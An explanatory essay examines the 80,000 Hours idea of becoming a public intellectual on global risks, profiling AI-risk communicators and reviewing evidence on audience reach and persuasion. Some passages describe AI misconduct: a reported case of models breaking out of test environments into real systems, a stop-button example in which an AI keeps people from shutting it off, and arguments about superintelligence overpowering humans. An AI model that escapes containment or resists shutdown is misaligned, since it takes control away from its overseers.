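# Becoming a public intellectual on global risks: the 80,000 Hours career idea and its record

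## What 80,000 Hours proposed, and for whom

A public intellectual brings expert or scholarly ideas to a wide audience through books, talks, interviews, columns, podcasts or videos. In August 2020 the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours put "become a public intellectual" on a list of promising careers outside its main recommendations. It thought the career might be especially valuable for people who could make the public aware of certain global catastrophic risks, or of how present actions affect the long-term future.

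80,000 Hours is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. It publishes research and a podcast, makes long videos about AI, advises people one to one and runs a job board. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Under its current strategy, it mainly targets English-speaking students and professionals aged 18 to 45 who are unusually able and open to thinking impartially about doing good (80,000 Hours, 2026).

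A global catastrophic risk is a threat that could do severe damage worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or uncontrolled AI. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Many people who work on these threats accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours holds a version of this view and has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In 2025 it shifted most of its new work to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people are paid for, as described in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The 2020 list predates that shift and is broader.

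### Six advisers and a short list

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours posted the first version, *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours’ priority paths*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 26 June 2020. According to the post, the staff asked six advisers which careers more people in effective altruism should explore, and which ones people, including those at 80,000 Hours, undervalued. If an idea came up twice, looked promising for the long-term future and did not already fall under a main recommendation, the staff presumed it worth including. They then "spent a little time looking into each one".

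So two mentions among six people could have been enough. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, and 80,000 Hours was open about it, but it provides very little evidence about whether the career works.

The August version, 80,000 Hours' *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, had fourteen entries, from information security to the history of large social trends. They were not among the main recommendations for different reasons. Information security had not been investigated much. Research management looked less valuable than the top careers for a person who could succeed at either. 80,000 Hours gave becoming a public intellectual as an example of a career that had clear potential to do a lot of good but that it could not recommend widely, because such careers have room for few people, carry unusual risk, or both. The risks include failing and, if the advocate is careless,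 doing harm.

The entry also named effective altruism as a cause worth publicising, along with concern for foreigners, nonhuman animals and future people. 80,000 Hours wanted people with strong personal fit, meaning a good chance of doing well in a career compared with others who might enter it. For every career on the list, it also wanted people who liked working out their own route to impact, since their colleagues might not share that goal. It invited academics to get in touch if they shared its priorities and were already having some success with a blog or podcast.

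### The case for communicating

The 2020 entry said that public intellectuals can do a great deal of good but gave little argument for it. Todd and Hilton (2023) gave a proper argument in *Communicating ideas*, which describes communication as a skill useful in many different jobs. Their argument has three steps.

Someone who persuades two others to work on a problem has potentially done twice as much as someone who works on it alone. Those two may persuade more people, and the idea can outlive the campaign for it. *Communicating ideas*, the current text of 80,000 Hours' profile, gives two main examples. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet virologist, lobbied the World Health Organization to begin eradicating smallpox, which killed around 400 million people in the twentieth century. Rosa Parks refused to give up a bus seat in 1955, which set off a boycott that she and local civil rights organisers had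 prepared for.

These are good stories, but 80,000 Hours chose both from among successful efforts, so they don't show how often such efforts succeed. Zhdanov is also an odd model for a public intellectual, because the same profile describes his audience as roughly a hundred specialist policymakers, whom he didn't need to be famous to reach.

The next argument is that this work is neglected. Nobody makes much money by spreading ideas chosen for their importance to society. The ideas most worth spreading are also the ones few people accept yet, so the person who spreads them can expect discomfort and perhaps decades of waiting. If the market leaves this work undone, an extra person doing it should have more counterfactual impact, which is the difference they make compared with what would have happened without them.

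Although these messages are neglected, many people want the kind of platform needed to spread them. 80,000 Hours cites a poll in which YouTuber was the career that young people wanted most, and notes that under 1% of YouTube channels have more than 100,000 subscribers. It warns that people in the most crowded fields, such as film, may spend much of their careers making whatever sells. It suggests that those who do get established give perhaps 20% of their time to projects they think socially valuable. A would-be communicator therefore competes for attention with everyone who wants it for other reasons, and may have to spend years talking about something else to win it.

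Lastly, the most successful communicators influence millions of people, while others struggle to persuade more than a few friends. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a handful of people account for most of the total influence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people set out to become public intellectuals. Ninety never find an audience and achieve nothing. Nine build a modest following and do 20 units of good each. One reaches millions and does 2,000 units. The total is 2,180 units, so the expected value of trying (each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability, then added up) is 21.8. Each of them could instead do 10 units of good in a steady job at a useful charity. A person who cares only about the total good should choose the public career, although nine out of ten people who choose it would have done more good in the steady job.

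More than 90% of that total comes from one person. If the number of entrants grows, and the number of modest followings grows in proportion, but the public still has attention for only one star, the average drops to 11.8 units with 200 entrants. With 300 it is about 8.5, which is less than the steady job provides. A career that is excellent for the right person can therefore be bad advice for a large group.

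The same calculation applies to a single person estimating their own odds. The gamble is worth taking at a 1 in 100 chance of stardom but not at 1 in 300, and I doubt many people could tell which of those odds they face. Personal fit therefore matters much more here than in a career where most entrants do about equally well. 80,000 Hours considers expected value an underrated way to handle uncertainty but does not take the calculations literally.

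### Academia as a way in

80,000 Hours suggested in 2020 that academia may be a good place to start, because academics have to become expert in something, they get a lot of practice writing, and their profession's standards lend their opinions credibility. All of that is true, and the credibility is hard to get any other way.

80,000 Hours said that becoming a successful public intellectual is probably harder than becoming a successful academic, because it often takes some academic success as well as excellent communication skills and a lot of time spent building a profile. In the same list's entry on historians, it warned that academia is short of positions and that the humanities in particular offer few fallback options, so an economics PhD looked safer.

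This path is also slow, since a doctorate takes perhaps five years and a reputation takes longer. 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, and gives more weight to 2030–2035 than to any earlier date. Someone who begins a PhD today to speak about AI with authority might finish after the important decisions have been made.

Authority need not come from a university post either. None of the five guests whose interviews 80,000 Hours recommends on its current page about the career is an academic by profession. They include the journalist Ezra Klein and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *AI safety advocacy*, 80,000 Hours' separate review of campaigning and lobbying work, some advocates reported that candidates occasionally overestimate how much deep expertise they need.

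The advice is strongest for people who already have an academic post or would want one anyway. They can try a blog or podcast on the side, and if it attracts no audience, they still have their job. The case is much weaker for someone who would enter academia only to reach the public.

### How the advice changed

The following year, 80,000 Hours gave the idea its own page, *Public intellectual* (Koehler, 2021), which described it as a high-risk path with potentially very high impact. The 2023 skill profile is more practical. It focuses more on whether a person can make things that other people want to read or watch than on who deserves to be called an intellectual.

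80,000 Hours lists several signs that someone might suit this path: they can write or make videos for a few hours a day and finish something, people find them clear, and they consume a lot of the medium they want to work in. Social ease helps, though an awkward person can write a very good blog. It advises a blogger who posts once a month without success to look for ways to write a lot more. Beginners don't need to cover important subjects at first, as long as they intend to bring them in later.

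The profile also sets targets, which 80,000 Hours calls "extremely rough guides", for what might look promising after two to four years:

| Medium | Promising after two to four years |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Often 100,000 views per video |
| TikTok | Often 100,000 likes per video |
| Podcast | Over 1,000 subscribers and about 3,000 downloads for a typical episode |
| Newsletter or blog | Over 5,000 subscribers |
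| Twitter | 10,000 followers |
| Mainstream press | Pieces in more than two major publications |

The targets of 100,000 video views and 3,000 podcast downloads may represent similar amounts of audience time. If the average viewer watches for two minutes, 100,000 views come to 200,000 minutes of watching. If 3,000 listeners each finish an hour-long podcast, that makes 180,000 minutes of listening.

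The targets measure reach, but not how accurately the audience understands an idea (its fidelity), what they do next, or whether any of it does good. 80,000 Hours recognises this and advises readers to build the largest "impact-adjusted" audience they can, which may well be a small and influential one. The fuller copy of the profile, 80,000 Hours' *Communicating ideas*, recommends books and podcasts for complex ideas. It also has readers compare possible messages by multiplying four factors: how much good would follow if the idea spread, how few of the audience know it already, how much it interests them, and how much it interests the communicator. Because the factors multiply, a vital message that bores its audience scores close to zero. But impact has no equivalent of a view count, so a creator who relies on the available numbers will tend to pursue popularity.

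80,000 Hours has since retitled the page *Public communication*, dropping the word "intellectual". Six years on, the text still uses the old term and repeats most of the 2020 entry almost word for word, with podcasters and YouTubers added to the non-academics. 80,000 Hours rates the career "sometimes recommended", calls it exceptionally competitive, and describes its own investigation as shallow.

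80,000 Hours has given more attention to related careers. It has done a medium-depth investigation of journalism and an in-depth one of AI safety advocacy, and it presents both as the best option for some people if their fit is good enough. In September 2026, the menu on its page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* featured advocacy among the AI careers and journalism among the other top paths, but did not include public communication in either group.

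That is consistent with the organisation's decision to make communicating the risks of AI one of its priorities in 2025. An organisation with a staff and an existing audience can survive a run of videos that few people watch, but a 24-year-old with a new channel mostly can't. For many people with a gift for explaining things, a job on such a team is probably a better choice than starting a channel of their own.

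### When the public already agrees

By late 2026 the argument's claim of neglect needed another look, at least for AI, because the message was no longer obscure. Money and staff still seem short, however. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy as the most under-resourced part of their field relative to its importance. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) called grassroots and communications work arguably the most underfunded area of all, though Gates founded a grassroots group and is hardly neutral.

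*Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) started from this point. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote on 25 November that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue lacks salience. Salience is how important an issue is to someone compared with other issues, as distinct from which side they take on it, so a person who tells a pollster that AI frightens them can still vote entirely on the price of groceries.

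Wiblin argued that politicians fear public opinion, and most of all fear being blamed for a disaster after ignoring warnings. He thought that if AI risk became the country's first priority, or perhaps its second or third, the US government could stop a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, with little difficulty. Only a few thousand people have the technical knowledge to try to build it, and the machines they need come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations.

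In its 2020 entry, 80,000 Hours hoped public intellectuals would build awareness. If Wiblin is right, people are already largely aware of AI risk, and the remaining work is to move it up their list of worries. A famous explainer can help with that, but Wiblin first asked readers to talk candidly to friends and colleagues, post their real opinions online, and contact their elected representatives, none of which requires a platform. Wiblin expects opinion to keep shifting quickly, with sudden jumps after AI incidents. The claim that a worried public will lead the government to act is a prediction, and it is the hardest part of the argument to check in advance.

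## How communicators on AI risk and longtermism gained a hearing

The best-known communicators on AI risk and longtermism gained a hearing in four ways: through an academic post, a scientific reputation, an audience they built from nothing, and a job inside an AI company. Only the first looks much like the path 80,000 Hours suggested in 2020.

### Two Oxford philosophers

The moral philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill co-founded Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009. Its members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. MacAskill later co-founded 80,000 Hours, whose advice to start in academia describes the route he took.

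Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks and the long-term future. He described the ways humanity could lose its future and estimated the odds of each. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. AI whose goals conflict with ours accounted for most of that, at 1 in 10. Engineered pandemics came next at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change were about 1 in 1,000 each. Ord warned that any of these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

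The book reached at least one head of government. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2021, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, compared humanity to a teenager and credited Ord with the remark that we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble. But the speech was about climate change, which Ord considered about a hundred times less likely than AI to end humanity's prospects.

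MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) made the case for longtermism to a general audience, arguing that future people matter morally, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that people alive today can affect how their lives go. *Time* put effective altruism on its cover that August, *The New Yorker* ran a long profile of MacAskill, and Elon Musk recommended the book to his followers as a close match for his own philosophy. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller.

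MacAskill estimated that *What We Owe the Future* took over a decade of full-time work, counting his collaborators' time, with almost two years of that spent checking facts. A lecturer blogging alone doesn't have those resources. An author also needs a university that supports this kind of work, and Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 after several years of restricting its hiring and fundraising. MacAskill's reputation was tied to that of effective altruism, and FTX, the crypto exchange run by the movement's most famous donor, collapsed three months after the book came out.

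### A scientist at the end of his career

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades working on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, including long periods when most of his field thought they were a dead end. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2018 and the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. His expertise made it hard to dismiss his public warnings about AI as uninformed.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, to talk freely about the risks of AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. He told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought general AI was decades away. He had no book to promote, but he gave interviews and lectures. Also in May, he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed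 it too.

Lichtenberg reports that Hinton puts the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton later argued, at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, that people will fail to keep AI submissive once it is smarter than they are, and that developers should try to give it something like a mother's concern for her baby. Two months after that, he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

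Hinton's route is nearly useless as career advice, because it takes forty years and almost nobody who starts on it wins a Nobel Prize. His authority is also more limited than people assume. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still hiring them five years later. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has called the idea of AI taking over the world ridiculous, so people who defer to an eminent scientist on the question still have to choose which one.

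### Writers and video makers outside the university

Eliezer Yudkowsky never attended high school or college. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to build superintelligence and soon afterwards to work out how to make it safe. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote hundreds of blog posts, often one a day, first on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson and then on LessWrong, the forum he started. Most were about how to reason well. He then wrote a Harry Potter fan fiction novel of more than 600,000 words, whose hero thinks like a scientist, and published it free online.

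The essays and the novel were an unusual way to prepare for a campaign against AI, but they fit the later 80,000 Hours advice that beginners can start with other subjects. They attracted programmers, mathematicians and a few rich donors, who then read his writing on AI. Some of those readers went to work on AI, and critics say he sped up the development of the technology he was warning about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't get much attention from the wider public until March 2023, when *Time* published his essay calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. People in the room laughed when a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die.

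*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September 2025. Yudkowsky wrote it with Nate Soares, a former software engineer who is now MIRI's president. They argue that developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose the goals the systems end up with. They say a superintelligence made this way would pursue goals that have no place for humans, and would win any conflict with us. They want an international ban on building one.

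Yudkowsky took 25 years to get from a new institute to a bestselling book. For most of that time he lived on donations, with no degree or other profession to rely on.

Robert Miles took a gentler version of this path. He was a research student at the University of Nottingham when he began to appear on Computerphile, a YouTube channel on which computer scientists explain their subject. In 2017 he started his own channel about AI safety. In his best-known Computerphile video, he asks the viewer to imagine a robot told to make a cup of tea. Pressing the robot's stop button would prevent it from making the tea, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. Miles then shows how each of the obvious fixes fails.

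Miles's channel has more than 100,000 subscribers, which puts it in the top 1% on YouTube. Viewers get an accurate account of technical research from someone who clearly enjoys it. Miles depends on supporters' donations and works slowly, and he once went more than a year between videos on his main channel.

### The employee who quit

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, became famous overnight when he announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. His reason was that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

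He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on its model GPT-4o before moving to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, places him on the pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. His work on the technology he warned about gave him his standing.

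Coxon also gave up equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before it would have vested, he said in an interview with Mills (2026), published as *Scoop*. He told her he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That is a decent answer to people who think AI companies spread fear as marketing, although he still has equity in OpenAI.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. An article in Fortune (2026) criticized him for providing no emails or screenshots and proposing no legislation. Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believed, which they could confirm without documents, so this was not the serious fault it would have been in someone exposing misconduct. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly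 confirmed Coxon's account and estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10%. Two more of the company's safety researchers also backed the account.

The posts passed 100 million views overnight and stood at 115 million by the following evening. News reports, including the Associated Press story that Fortune published, often treated these views as a count of people, but X can count the same user more than once. If the average person saw the posts four times (an invented figure), 100 million views would mean 25 million people, some of whom would not have read to the end.

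Even so, he did far better than people who had said much the same thing from more senior positions. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, describes one of them, Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic. Lichtenberg collected the view counts:

| Who resigned | Position | When | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
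| Mrinank Sharma | Led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, four months at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Coxon attributed it to timing. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Lichtenberg agreed about the timing but pointed to public anger about data centres. By September, at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built near them. He added that a popular claim can become more popular because people find it more plausible the more often they hear it, whether or not it is true.

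Style may have mattered too. Sharma's letter was cryptic and full of poetry, according to Landymore, while Coxon wrote in plain sentences that anyone could repeat. Coxon had also given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, so at least some of the publicity was planned. One huge success and a few smaller ones are too few cases to show how much each factor contributed.

Within about two days of the posts, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause AI development. The posts also drew a backlash.

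Coxon spent the rest of that week giving interviews, including to *Wired*, *Time* and CBS. He had a Wikipedia article within a day. He told *Wired* that he might write independent commentary, and said he admired *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superintelligence could arrive. If AI did not get out of control, he might work for an auditor or other outside body that checks on AI companies. Both were still only plans in September.

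Former insiders have to make something new to keep being heard, because they can resign only once and what they know about their old company soon goes out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise the company. A year later he was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Vice President JD Vance said he had read.

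### Does academia still look like the place to start?

Longtermism is a claim in moral philosophy, and there are obvious objections to it, such as that nobody can predict the effects of their actions centuries ahead. Ord and MacAskill had spent years answering such objections in front of other philosophers, so publishers and editors had good reason to take them seriously.

The case for an academic career is weaker for AI risk. Hinton made his name through academic research, but not in order to become a communicator. Yudkowsky, Soares and Coxon did not rely on a university post, and Miles got his break as a student. By 2026 the most advanced systems were inside companies, and someone who had worked on them could describe things that a professor could only read about. A few years at one of these companies might now give a communicator more authority than a doctorate, and would take less time.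 The drawback is that they would probably be helping to build advanced AI.

The people in this section were chosen because they succeeded, so their careers offer little evidence about anyone else's odds. Estimating those odds would require counting everybody who tried, including the philosophers whose books sold 400 copies and the bloggers who gave up after two years, and nobody keeps a list of them. Yudkowsky's persistence looks admirable now that he has a bestseller, but plenty of people have been just as persistent without succeeding.

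In this small set of resignations, Coxon's posts account for more than nine-tenths of all the views in the table, which fits the heavy-tailed pattern that 80,000 Hours describes. Leike and Sharma were also successes, since the press covered both, and the table would not include an engineer who quit over safety and told only 300 followers.

### Careful or blunt

Communicators on AI risk and longtermism disagree about how to use the public's attention once they have it. Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism set out one position in *The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas* (2017), judging channels by how many ideas they have room for, how much detail they allow, whether people meet the ideas in a setting where they might change their minds, and whether the communicator can see how people react and adjust. A long conversation does well on all four criteria, while a newspaper article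 or a viral post does badly on most of them.

The reasoning is that people pass on what they understood, which may not be what the communicator meant. Early press coverage of 80,000 Hours focused on its suggestion that some people should take a high-paying job and give the money away. Many readers concluded that effective altruism was only this, and the organisation spent years correcting them. When a large audience misunderstands an idea, the error spreads and the first impression is hard to replace, while a small audience that understands the idea can explain it to others properly.

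Coxon's week in the news is good evidence for this. Fortune's headline was about what he saw in three years "at the lab", but he had spent most of that time at a different company. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about four years away. Hubinger told readers that Coxon was correct, but gave a figure for the next ten years. On television, Coxon said that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*, as CBS News reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). Many researchers have spent years trying to stop people from picturing that film.

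MIRI chose the opposite approach and planned to tell everyone exactly what it believed, including the parts that sounded extreme. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, wrote that the institute wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She favored being blunt because she thought audiences were tired of political messaging and could tell when someone was managing them.

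There are good reasons for this approach. MIRI thinks there may not be much time left for slower channels. If experts believe that a technology could kill everyone but only mention it in careful academic language, people will reasonably assume that it isn't urgent. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares wrote that, in his experience, officials took the danger more seriously when he spoke about it as an obvious and sensible concern than when people raised it apologetically. The public also doesn't need to follow every step of an argument to act on it, and plenty of people opposed nuclear testing without knowing any physics.

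*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was the biggest test of the blunt approach before Coxon. It made the New York Times bestseller list in its first week. Its endorsers included the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the actor Stephen Fry and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. The extreme title didn't stop respectable people from endorsing the book. The endorsements and the bestseller ranking are weak evidence of anything more, because publishers ask for endorsements and print the good ones, and a book can make the list by selling several thousand copies in a week.

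*The Guardian* reviewed the book favourably, but in *The New York Times* Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. MacAskill was glad to see people take AI takeover seriously but found the arguments disappointing. He thought the book relied too heavily on a comparison with human evolution, and that a ban was very unlikely and could do harm if governments carried it out badly.

The book doesn't settle the dispute, partly because it supports both sides. Its title is very blunt, but it also has more than 200 pages of argument and a website with long answers to objections, which is the sort of detail Vaughan wanted. It also held people's attention for much longer than a post does. If 100,000 people read it for six hours each, that would be 600,000 hours of attention, while a hundred million views at five seconds each would come to about 139,000 hours. Only the number of views is real,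 but the comparison shows how a book could hold more of the public's attention than the most successful post of the year.

Some messages are also easier to shorten without distortion than others. "Don't build superintelligence yet" changes little when a stranger repeats it, but "Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority" easily turns into the claim that future people matter more than anyone alive today, which MacAskill did not argue in his book. Longtermists therefore have more reason to choose their channels carefully than people campaigning for a ban.

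Much of the argument about tone is really about how likely the disaster is. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so for them the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is accurate. Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 over a century. He could state that estimate just as forcefully, but their title would misrepresent it.

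## What an audience does with the message

Communicators on AI risk, whether blunt or careful, hope to start the same chain of events. People notice the message and some believe it. A few come to care about it more than about other issues, and fewer still change careers, write to a politician or vote differently. The evidence is weaker for the later steps. For example, YouTube counts a video's views, but nobody knows how many votes the video has changed.

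### What a dollar of attention buys

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) tried to estimate how much attention AI safety videos get per dollar. They followed the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes estimates of how much good health charities do per dollar. The question was also a practical one, because Chen works for Manifund, which funds some of these videos.

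They start from the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one person, and adjust it for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

Dividing by the cost of the videos gives a figure per dollar. The first three terms are ordinary measurements. If a 12-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, it yields about 400,000 viewer-minutes.

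The other three are judgements. Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world and rises with influence, money or talent. Abramovitch suggests it might reach a billion for an audience of just the US president. Fidelity covers how important a message is and how well it gets across, with the average Robert Miles video set at 1. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the person doing the calculation wants to spread. A donor who most wants viewers to take up AI safety careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a pause video 0.5.

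For Miles, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes. He put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years. That makes 31.6 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. With fidelity and alignment both at 1, the result then depends entirely on the audience weight:

| Audience weight | Where the weight comes from | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Abramovitch's choice for Miles | 379 |
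| 7 | An average American, if income is the guide | 221 |
| 4 | Abramovitch's choice for Rational Animations, an animated channel | 126 |
| 1 | A random person anywhere in the world | 32 |

YouTube and Super Bowl adverts both buy about 8 unadjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Miles gets 32, four times as many, which is good but not astonishing. The rest of his advantage comes from the adjustment factor of 12.

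Abramovitch arrived at the 12 after asking about 50 people, most of them in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Michael Trazzi, who also makes videos about AI safety, objected that people thought of Miles first because he had started first. That is probably part of the reason, but the three careers are an actual result, and the estimate includes very few of those.

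The measurements were also unreliable. Miles replied on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* that he had received only about $300,000 and that people had watched his own channel for 46 million minutes. His Computerphile videos added an estimated 97 million. He concluded that Abramovitch had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen answered that the $1 million included the value of Miles's unpaid time, and Computerphile's production costs should also be counted if its viewers are.

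Trazzi had a similar complaint. Abramovitch had listed Trazzi's TikTok account at 18, and Trazzi recalculated it as 389, mostly because the original estimate of viewing time was about a tenth of the true one. They also disagreed about cost. Trazzi counted $8,000 of grant money, while Abramovitch counted $26,000, including weeks of unpaid work, as he had for everyone else. Using the higher cost, Trazzi got 160 minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality. Abramovitch gave a minute of this TikTok content a quality weight of 0.1 and Trazzi gave it about 1, so the adjusted figure is 16 with Abramovitch's weight and about 160 with Trazzi's.

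Other readers questioned using minutes watched as the measure. One would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, because the most important points come first. Abramovitch would prefer the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. The choice of measure matters a great deal. When a commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, while Miles had 7.

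80,000 Hours has a stake in this because it runs a channel of its own, AI in Context. The channel had made one big video by then, which cost about $126,000, including staff time, and still did well per dollar. A member of the team warned that the next one would probably do worse, because a channel's first hit is often partly luck. The list also left out channels that had started and collapsed.

The most serious criticism was that people can watch a video without acting on it. One commenter compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases they prevent. Trazzi's most popular clip had 1.4 million views, and about 217,000 people watched to the end. Only 11,000, fewer than 1 viewer in 100, began following the account, even though this takes only one tap.

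A small channel called Siliconversations did better by devoting a whole video to one request, that viewers email their representatives. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or 2.5 per 100 views, though the share of viewers who wrote would be lower if some emailed several politicians. Rational Animations, a far bigger channel, made a video with the same campaign group, ControlAI, that led to many fewer emails. These counts don't measure whether the emails changed any politician's mind.

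Abramovitch himself did not think the estimate should cause large shifts in funding. It is most useful for comparing similar channels whose owners have shared real data. It is an incomplete measure of good done because it does not measure whether audiences change their beliefs or act.

### Changing minds, and for how long

The simplest way to test a message is to ask people what they think before and after they hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports such a survey of 89 people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. But these people had chosen to attend, and their estimate was already high before the talk. The speaker and the moderator also ran the survey, which may have made attendees reluctant to say that the talk hadn't changed their minds.

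The Existential Risk Observatory, which mostly works through newspapers and magazines, used a looser test. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* covers ten surveys, each of 50 Americans or Dutch people. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of participants raised their estimate of the risk. The researchers counted any rise as a success, so a change from 5% to 6% counted as much as one from 5% to 50%. They counted any fall as no effect, so participants who became less worried did not offset those who became more worried. The group's founder later estimated an average lasting "conversion rate" of 22% and a total of 1.8 million people converted, but admitted that the audience figures behind the total may be too high.

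Including a control group, which sees no message or an unrelated one, deals with much of this problem. An experiment with 1,200 Americans compared frightening and hopeful messages about AI's existential risk with a control. The frightening message most increased people's sense of the danger and their support for a six-month pause. Support for regulation rose most with the hopeful message, partly because it made people think regulation would work.

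Other results suggest that the arguments alone move people very little. AI Impacts, a research group, tested arguments for AI risk on about 570 people, and their estimates rose by 1.3% on average, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. When the researchers added counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. The answers also changed depending on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so the estimates were probably not firmly held beliefs.

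None of these results establishes, through a properly controlled trial, how long a change of mind about AI risk lasts, so the best guide is research on persuasion about other subjects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), skilled human persuaders moved people's views by 7.3 percentage points in a written conversation. When researchers followed up with the same people, only 0.4 points remained, too little to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) is more encouraging. British adults talked politics with an AI for nine minutes on average, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

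If the 20-point jump at Harvard faded at those rates, between 1 and 8 points would remain. This is only a rough estimate, because a book talk differs from an online chat with a stranger. These trials also test a single exposure, whereas a podcast listener might hear the same case every week for two years. Abramovitch thinks people often need one to three years of contact with such ideas before making a major career change, so a month-long trial would miss most of them.

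### Extinction or jobs

In November 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to involve the public in AI policy, argued that communicators had picked the wrong subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that three years of extinction warnings from famous people had not produced a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low, and searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

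They gave three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI that rapidly improves itself seems far-fetched. And they engage most with things they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with an event that has never happened to anyone.

To test this, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. According to the summary, existential risk was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

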